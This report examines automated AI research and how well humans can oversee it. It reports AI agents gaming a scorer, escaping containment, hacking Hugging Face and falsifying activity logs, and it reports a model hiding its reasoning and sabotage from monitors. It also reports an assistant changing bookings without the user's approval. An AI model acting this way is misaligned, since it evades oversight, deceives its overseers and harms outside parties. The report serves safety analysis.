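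In Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, warns that engineers can become "rubber stamps" because they cannot check AI agents' work in time. The company's figures partly support him. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. But a reviewer who approved code without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong.

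There was no obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged into the shared code fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, the developer responsible for it was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. The researchers treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss any fault nobody has noticed, and developers may have given AI the safer changes.

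This limitation matters more for AI research than for business software. Customers soon complain about a bug that crashes a product, but a mistake that slightly distorts a model's training data could go unnoticed for months, and its effects would carry over to the next model.

Evidence on human review in open-source software appears mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than those written by people. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without any explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that output had risen in leading open-source AI projects while human review comments per line of code had fallen.

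The company's data suggest that AI-written code can draw more attention than other code even as review declines overall. AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, but the share of all pull requests with comments nearly halved. Comparing AI-written and human-written code from the same period cannot reveal a decline that affects both.

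Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much work their agents do, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that none of these figures measures whether staff understand that work. Outsiders have to rely mostly on anecdotes. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool, described a development process there in which people step in only when something unusual happens.

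Bodkin and colleagues chose these examples to argue for a new kind of audit, so the examples may not be typical. But they also cite randomised experiments that give the concern some support. Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at debugging, and on average they were not significantly faster. If the same happens to AI researchers, it would bear out Chan and colleagues' concern that people who do less of the research lose the skill to supervise it.

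### Reading the model's reasoning

People who cannot read all the code can still monitor how an AI system does its work. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and a second AI system can search it for signs of cheating or sabotage. This takes much less human time than checking every result, but it works only if the model writes down the reasoning that would reveal such behavior.

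OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that this kind of monitoring worked less well on its new model, GPT-6 Astra, than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The model's technical documentation calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

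These results mainly show what Astra can do when someone tells it to hide. OpenAI found no sign that it concealed messages inside innocent-looking text, and judged it better aligned overall than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the flagging system relied partly on written reasoning, Astra may have received fewer flags partly because its reasoning revealed less.

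The decline was not a complete surprise. Gizmodo notes that a 2025 paper co-written by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues had called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI. Competition may now weaken it further. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The safety experts Fortune interviewed feared that other companies would copy this design and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily blame it for Astra's results.

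OpenAI responded by monitoring more of what Astra does, including all its tool use in the version sold to customers, but each check of the model's reasoning may now reveal less.

### How long it took to recognise the July attack

Cao suggests judging oversight by how long engineers take both to notice a problem and to recognise how serious it is. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case for measuring this. Most of the dates come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

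| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message for other agents during training | |
| About 26 May | Gained internet access they were not supposed to have | An OpenAI team saw some of this activity |
| 27 June | Explored the internal network during a security test | Staff investigated an alert and decided the test could continue |
| 5 July | Had already taken over a shared software service | Staff took the service offline, then resumed testing on 7 July |
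| 8 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face detected the attack and cut off access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI investigated a new alert, stopped the tests and traced the attack to its agents |

OpenAI's staff first saw part of the problem about eight weeks before the company understood it. Eleven days passed between the agents' escape on 8 July and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. Hugging Face responded much faster, cutting off access two days after the agents entered its main systems, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI, so AI can also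 strengthen oversight.

In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. But people familiar with the investigation said in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI's own alert came six days after Hugging Face had ended the attack. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack affected its data. Willison (2026) explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI made the connection only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

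The sequence suggests that OpenAI's greatest weakness was judging the evidence it had. Its security tool worked on 27 June, and staff correctly traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board, but they let the test continue. OpenAI writes that the leaders of incident response did not yet understand how significant the agents' communication was.

OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about their attempts to deceive the test. But the company made this claim in hindsight, and the newer Astra is less likely to write such things down. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it.

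Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They examined what the agents did, but not how OpenAI detected it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

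They also found that agents had successfully falsified part of the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, always on a small scale, which is a difficulty for anyone who relies on activity records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different records, but the public accounts do not make this clear. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents were also able to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool.

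### What the agents needed, and what people could still do

The agents need not be conscious to behave as these accounts describe. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could pass tasks that were impossible to do honestly. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack, which they recognised as unethical and outside their task but thought would help the group.

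The agents had some functional self-awareness. They knew that a scorer would judge them and believed, wrongly, that it would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. This understanding of their situation, though inaccurate, was enough to make them try to hide the evidence.

The agents did not redesign themselves either. The closest link to self-improvement is that the research model behind most of the attack had trained while agents could already use the first message board. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one training run. A company can therefore strengthen unwanted behaviour from one model version to the next without any agent planning it.

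People did regain control. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the affected family of models by 23 July, but one more version turned up on 29 July, and staff shut that down too. OpenAI stopped training and running the main research model on 25 July. It also paused other work, and in August it was still holding back many tasks until they met stricter security standards. The agents had not resisted in any lasting way. Many of their runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, which slowed the attack before Hugging Face cut it off.

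### Test errors or early warnings

OpenAI describes the attack as an "outlier scenario". It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability, and had accidentally given some agents impossible tasks. In later preliminary experiments, the instructions and software used in its products made agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, and the security lessons are mostly old ones, such as isolating untrusted programs and limiting what stolen credentials can access.

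Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, disagrees. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last one we get.

Mistakes in the test explain much of why the attack went so far, but they don't explain well why the agents tried. The first messages and attempts to get round restrictions came in May, during training on ordinary tasks such as filling in a spreadsheet. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. In September, according to Cybernews, another OpenAI agent reached the internet from an environment meant to be isolated, and the company paused some of its most advanced training.

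Agents also overstep outside tests, though the one everyday case here is far less serious. ASD (2026), Australia's cyber security and intelligence agency, describes an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved either action, and the assistant could not undo them.

The evidence therefore favours treating the July attack as an early warning about agents that exceed their authority to complete a task, rather than about machines with a settled aim of escaping human control. Better test design would make such cases rarer but would not eliminate them. OpenAI itself says that, at the scale of its training, it is hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. Some agents will keep being given impossible tasks, and the damage they do will depend on how quickly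 someone recognises what they are doing and whether that person is willing to stop the run.

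## What experts expect

How long people have to improve their oversight of AI depends on when it can do most AI research without them. No experiment can measure that in advance, so researchers have surveyed experts, and some experts have published their own predicted dates. These forecasts show what informed people believe and how widely they disagree, but they can't show whether the self-improvement loop would keep accelerating, because they add no new data on the returns to research, computing power or any other part of the mechanism.

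### Surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that three of these surveys asked directly about the intelligence explosion. Participants read an argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including in AI itself, and that within five years this could make progress more than ten times as fast. They judged how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct". The median answer was "41–60%" in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and between 232 and 386 people answered each time.

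Opinions varied widely around that steady median. In the 2016 results, published in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 29% of respondents thought the argument likely to be correct, 21% gave it about even odds, and 50% thought it unlikely. In all three surveys, the median respondent saw only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and a 50% or 60% chance, depending on the survey, that it would be within 30 years.

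The fourth survey dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and about 10% replied. The median respondent expected an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. In 2016 the date had been 2061. When the survey instead asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. AI Impacts does not know why the different wording moved the date by 56 years, far more than the 19-year change between 2016 and 2024.

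The survey also asked about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the average was about 18%. This question comes closest to loss of control, but it covers every way AI could cause these outcomes, with or without self-improvement.

A more recent panel gave later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. To qualify,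 the system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. News reports often leave out this condition. With it included, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2039.

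None of these dates is specifically for AI taking over AI research. Cybernews came closer with an online poll of 103 AI researchers, held between 1 and 9 October 2026, that asked about recursive self-improvement with little human involvement. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 26% said this already existed, 21% expected it within two years, 35% in three to 25 years, and 3% never. Even if the sample had been random, the margin of error on the first figure would be about eight or nine percentage points.

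Almost two-thirds of those polled found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet when asked for the main danger of the next ten years, the largest group, 38%, chose malicious use by people, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*

### Interviews with 25 researchers

Surveys rarely record why people hold their views. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, from August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

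Twenty of the 25 experts interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Most thought it would make the other risks worse, because every dangerous capability would arrive sooner. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Computing power was the constraint mentioned most often, in 11 interviews. Fifteen experts distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. In the shadow evaluations a year later, agents did fall short more on judgement than on engineering.

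The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. A PhD student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because even experts can't recognise such ideas in advance.

The figure of 20 out of 25 is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or recommendations. They also defined automated AI research broadly, to include any system that contributes meaningfully to building leading models. Field coded the themes alone and used Claude to sort some answers into categories. At least one count is inconsistent. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies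 to increasingly keep such systems for internal use, but according to the results section, it was half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer.

None of the 14 core interview questions, and none of the questions from the other surveys described here, is about self-awareness or consciousness. One company researcher said that a model must be able to judge and rank its own answers before it can improve by itself, but a model could do that without knowing anything about its own workings. These surveys therefore provide no support for the popular idea that people will lose control of AI once it becomes self-aware.

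### Dates from companies and forecasters

People at AI companies name much earlier dates. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a roughly 60% chance of an AI building its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Elon Musk said in March that fully automated improvement of xAI's models might come by the end of 2026, "but not later" than 2027, according to the Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI's March 2028 date for an automated AI researcher is a target rather than a prediction. The company says it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely.

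The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has published the most detailed timelines and revised them several times. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, placed the intelligence explosion in 2027. A co-author explained in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, that 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year. His median, the year by which he thought an intelligence explosion had an even chance of happening, was 2028, and some of the team had medians in the early 2030s.

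In December 2025 the AI Futures Project introduced a new model that put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its old one. *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes much of the delay to a lower estimate of how far AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The resulting dates were May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026). According to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, some newspapers made its change of mind look bigger than it was by comparing the new medians with the old most likely year.

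The model's first milestone is the "Automated Coder", reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to AI Futures Project, the original model used METR's task horizons to estimate how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, reaching this milestone would take. The forecast therefore assumes that success on longer benchmark tasks carries over to real work, an assumption Naam disputes. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group moved its dates slightly earlier again in an August update.

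### Revisions after METR's assessment

All the surveys described here predate METR's November 2026 finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Individual forecasters responded within weeks. The AI Futures Project published an update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, whose main conclusions the blogger Zvi quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. All the group's forecasters now thought a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which could take over AI research, would probably arrive in 2027. One of them, Eli Lifland, had previously given a median of about 2030. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

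These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. If governments or companies did, the dates could be wrong even if the forecasters understood the self-improvement loop perfectly. The forecasters named METR's report as the largest single influence on their revision, though much of its evidence remains secret.

Others reacted similarly. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, predicted very rapid progress and a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. Zvi reports that Benjamin Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's figures and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Todd's projection assumes that the remaining tasks will be about as easy to hand over as the first quarter of tasks, which probably included the easiest ones. When several people revise their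 dates because of the same report, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

Zvi also expects rapid progress but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting, and that much of the change in their expectations corrects for not having believed what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their own progress.

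### Why the answers differ

Much of the gap between 2027 and 2098 comes from people forecasting different things.

| Who gave the forecast, and when | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Even chance by 2042 |
| The same survey, with a different question | It is possible to automate every occupation | Even chance by 2098 |
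| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms leading professionals in all mainly non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | AI builds its successor with no human involvement | About 60% by the end of 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can take over AI research | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

The first and last forecasts in the table could both be right. AI research takes place mostly on computers, and a program can check many of its results, so AI might automate it years before nursing or plumbing. But if automated researchers caused an intelligence explosion, the other milestones should follow fairly soon. A person who expects full automation of AI research in 2027 and of all non-physical work only in 2050 must therefore think that the self-improvement loop will be weak or that something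 else will slow AI progress.

Survey results also depend on who answers. AI Impacts invites people who publish at major conferences, which probably under-represents staff at the leading companies, because those companies publish less than they used to. Their staff see unreleased models and internal data, but they also have a stake in the answer. Some sceptics told Field and colleagues that companies dependent on investors have a reason to exaggerate. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies.

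Academics have incentives too. One told the interviewers that anyone who brings up an intelligence explosion in academic circles risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Nor does a financial interest make a forecast wrong. By METR's figures, Anthropic progressed faster than some well-informed outsiders had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, whose model of research progress Tadepalli used, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

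Experts with similar backgrounds also disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the Forecasting Research Institute's expert forecasts came from differences between people and the rest from each person's own uncertainty. Reporting only a median date leaves out both sources of variation.

### How earlier forecasts fared

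Experts have often underestimated AI progress on forecasting questions that have since been resolved. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave it an 8.6% chance. AI reached that level in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Both groups also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

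The institute's current panel also underestimated progress. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% by the time the institute published *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the test had only 15 problems, according to a comment under the article. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and earlier models had together solved three.

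In spring 2026, the panel's median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed three weeks later, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

These mistaken forecasts were about benchmarks, where predictions are easiest to check. They are a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress on tests, but a weaker reason to expect full automation sooner, because that also depends on judgement, computing power and how well AI handles messy work. Forecasts of AI's wider effects have also erred by expecting change too soon. The singularity that Yudkowsky forecast for 2021 did not arrive, and in the OpenAI data that Naam used, progress on real tasks fell well short of what *AI 2027* predicted.

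The deadlines for some of the boldest forecasts will soon arrive, but it may be hard to agree on whether they came true. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define that prediction more precisely to make it testable, and concluded that it would probably not come true. Clark's forecast will also need a more precise definition, because a company could let AI do all the technical work on a new model while people still chose its goals and approved its release.

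## Technical limits and developers' own rules

Experts disagree widely about when AI could take over its own development, so a limit on the self-improvement loop should not depend on knowing the date. One approach is to build the limit into the system by allowing the system to change itself only after it proves that the change is an improvement.

### Proof before every change

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber worked out this approach in 2003 in his design for the Gödel machine. One part of the machine does its ordinary tasks. Another part, the proof searcher, starts from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, software and surroundings, and its goal, a formula for the total reward it can expect. The searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now brings more expected reward than keeping the old one and continuing to search. If it finds both, the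 machine switches. The new program can replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher.

Under Schmidhuber's rule, the proof must take account of what the machine might find by searching further, so every switch is the best available choice, provided that the axioms are true. If the machine instead accepted any change that beat its present program, a small gain might rule out a much larger one later.

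Such proofs are far too hard to find. The searcher tries out short programs that write proofs, and in the simplest version each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the search time. A 200-bit program, about 25 typed characters long, gets less than one part in 10^60 of that time. Some useful changes also have no proof at all, because any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1931. For language models the axioms are probably the biggest obstacle. Nobody can write down axioms that would let the searcher prove that a new mix of training data will make a model better at chemistry. Researchers have to train the model and measure the result, which is why the Darwin Gödel Machine replaced proofs with tests.

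Even a working Gödel machine would protect only the goal its designers wrote down. If they rewarded it for making paper clips, it would change its own code only after proving that the change would help it make more of them.

### The Löb obstacle

Proof is even harder when the machine must approve a successor that will make its own decisions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They used "tiling" to mean that each generation approves another that works the same way, like identical tiles laid across a floor.

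Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal system called T, that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. The justification looks simple:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes will be safe.

The agent has to prove each of these steps inside T, and it cannot prove step 2. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If □P means "T has a proof of P", the theorem runs:

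if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P

By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if I have a proof of P, then P is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway. If T could prove step 2 for every P, it could do so for the false statement 0 = 1, and by the theorem it would then prove 0 = 1. T would then contradict itself and be useless as a guide to safety. So a consistent T cannot prove that all its own proofs are reliable, and the agent cannot approve a successor that relies on them.

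The agent could check each of the successor's proofs before the successor acts, but then it would have to work out every decision in advance, leaving little point in building a cleverer successor. It could instead build a successor that uses a weaker formal system, because a stronger system can prove a weaker one reliable. That successor would have to do the same, so each generation could prove less than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways round the obstacle but no fully satisfactory one. Later researchers, including Scott Garrabrant and colleagues in 2016, studied systems that assign probabilities to mathematical claims. Such a system can have well-founded confidence in its own future judgement, though not certainty.

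Löb's theorem undermines the hope that a first, carefully verified machine could pass on a mathematical guarantee of safety to equally strong successors, so developers have to rely on evidence about each new system. The theorem does not prevent AI from building better AI, because no present system needs a proof before it acts.

### Tests and human approval

That evidence can come from automatic tests or from people who approve each change. Automatic tests are inexpensive and can run continuously, but they detect only the problems they measure. In PostTrainBench, the agent with the best scores was also caught cheating most often, and a model that can detect when it is being tested may behave well only during the test.

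A test can also let small losses add up. Suppose a company accepts any change that lowers a model's safety score by no more than 0.5%, because differences that small are usually noise. After 100 such changes, the score could have fallen by 39%, even though every change passed the test. Comparing each version with a fixed early version, as well as with the previous one, would reveal the decline.

A human reviewer can ask what a change is for and think of consequences that nobody wrote a test for. But reviewers run out of time, as they did at the software company that He and colleagues studied, and Conitzer expects them to defer to a system that seems to know better. Reviewing changes one at a time also makes it harder to see how they combine. For example, one change might let agents write to a log file to record their progress, and another might make a safety monitor read the same file. Each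 change is reasonable on its own, but together they let an agent edit the evidence that the monitor uses.

Using both tests and human reviewers helps most when they miss different harmful changes. If each misses a tenth of harmful changes, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one harmful change in a hundred gets past both. In practice their mistakes are related, because reviewers often rely on the test results. Since reviewers cannot read everything, they should probably concentrate on changes to the tests, the monitors and the training rewards, where one bad change can make many later approvals unreliable.

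### What the companies' rules require

The large AI companies also have rules for when AI research becomes heavily automated. OpenAI has worried about this since at least 2023. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes the company's first Preparedness Framework, which warned of a burst of progress that "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has the most detailed threshold. The table compares it with the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI's thresholds may change.

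| Threshold | Trigger | How the company judges it | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Measured and expected rate of progress, tests, staff surveys | Stronger security, full activity logs, alignment checks and a public risk report; delay only in certain competitive situations |
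| OpenAI, "High" | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Automated tests, followed by closer study by experts | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI researcher, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | The same | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
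| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | Tests meant to give warning before a model reaches the level | Stronger security, and a written safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | A model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | The same | The same, with still stronger security |

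The same speed-up could have very different consequences at the three companies. If AI doubled a company's pace, as METR thinks has roughly happened at Anthropic, that would meet Anthropic's threshold and probably Google DeepMind's lower one, which isn't defined by a number. But it would fall far short of the fivefold speed-up that would make OpenAI halt, so OpenAI's firmest rule may take effect only after safety review has become very difficult.

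Anthropic's doubling is also harder to reach than it seems. The policy gives the example of a company whose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate of progress would mean two years' gains in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9). If compute still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient each year instead of three. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant doubling the progress of AI, because readers could have taken the earlier wording to mean researchers' productivity. In Greenblatt's model, doubling research labour without adding chips makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

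The July revision narrowed the threshold again. Anthropic will not count it as crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", and that a steady trend does not indicate further acceleration. This makes sense for a threshold about speed, but Chan and colleagues warned that researchers could lose the skill to supervise AI even at a modest pace. Under the revised rule, a company could hand most of its research to AI without crossing the threshold, as long as progress stayed steady and AI could not replace all the researchers.

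Crossing the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. The company promises to delay development in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay for as long as it needs to match their precautions. Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and some have weak safeguards, which may be the most dangerous case. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing then.

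### Judging whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

These rules work only if a company can tell when it has reached the threshold, and this became difficult long before Anthropic announced that it had reached it. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the equivalent threshold in its previous policy, but acknowledged that confidently ruling out that a model had reached it was becoming harder and more subjective. The model had reached the top of most of the tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's judgement therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

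Anthropic published its next risk report in August. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" but was noticeably less sure of it, because models now did too well on its best tests for the results to be informative.

In a review published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, went further and said that "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have begun. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat.

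Anthropic answered five days later, in an amendment to the prospectus for its share sale. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic had said in an earlier version that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November the company said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, it had stated in the technical document for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was not certain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The policy allows for this because it counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

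Anthropic's promises to delay, and its obligation to have outsiders review a heavily redacted risk report, apply to "highly capable" *models*, which it defines as models that it concludes have crossed the threshold. If the company has crossed the threshold but none of its existing models has, it is unclear whether these commitments apply yet. The promise to delay when Anthropic is in the lead also covers a model that it is about to develop, but only if no competitor is close.

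If METR's suspicion about the July models is right, Anthropic took nearly four months to recognise that it had crossed the threshold. In that time it would have made progress that would have taken about eight months at its old pace. Better measurement might not have helped much. METR's range for the speed-up extends well to either side of 2, so it is too wide to show whether a threshold of exactly 2 has been crossed. A lower threshold with milder consequences would have given earlier warning, and Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add one.

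Responding to the August report, the blogger thezvi predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if a model technically crossed a company's threshold but seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find a way to ignore the event. The July revision partly fits this prediction. The November announcement counts against it, because Anthropic declared the threshold met even though the wording allowed it to wait.

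### Pauses and delays

Companies have also held back work when no threshold required it. After the July attack, OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. When another agent got round a network restriction in September, OpenAI paused training and other work with its most capable models, and said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards. These pauses delayed work on the company's most valuable models, but they came after the failures and so could only limit further damage.

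In an essay on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, which will last at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called it "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Amodei still opposes a general halt, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" to stop AI development (also quoted by Common Dreams).

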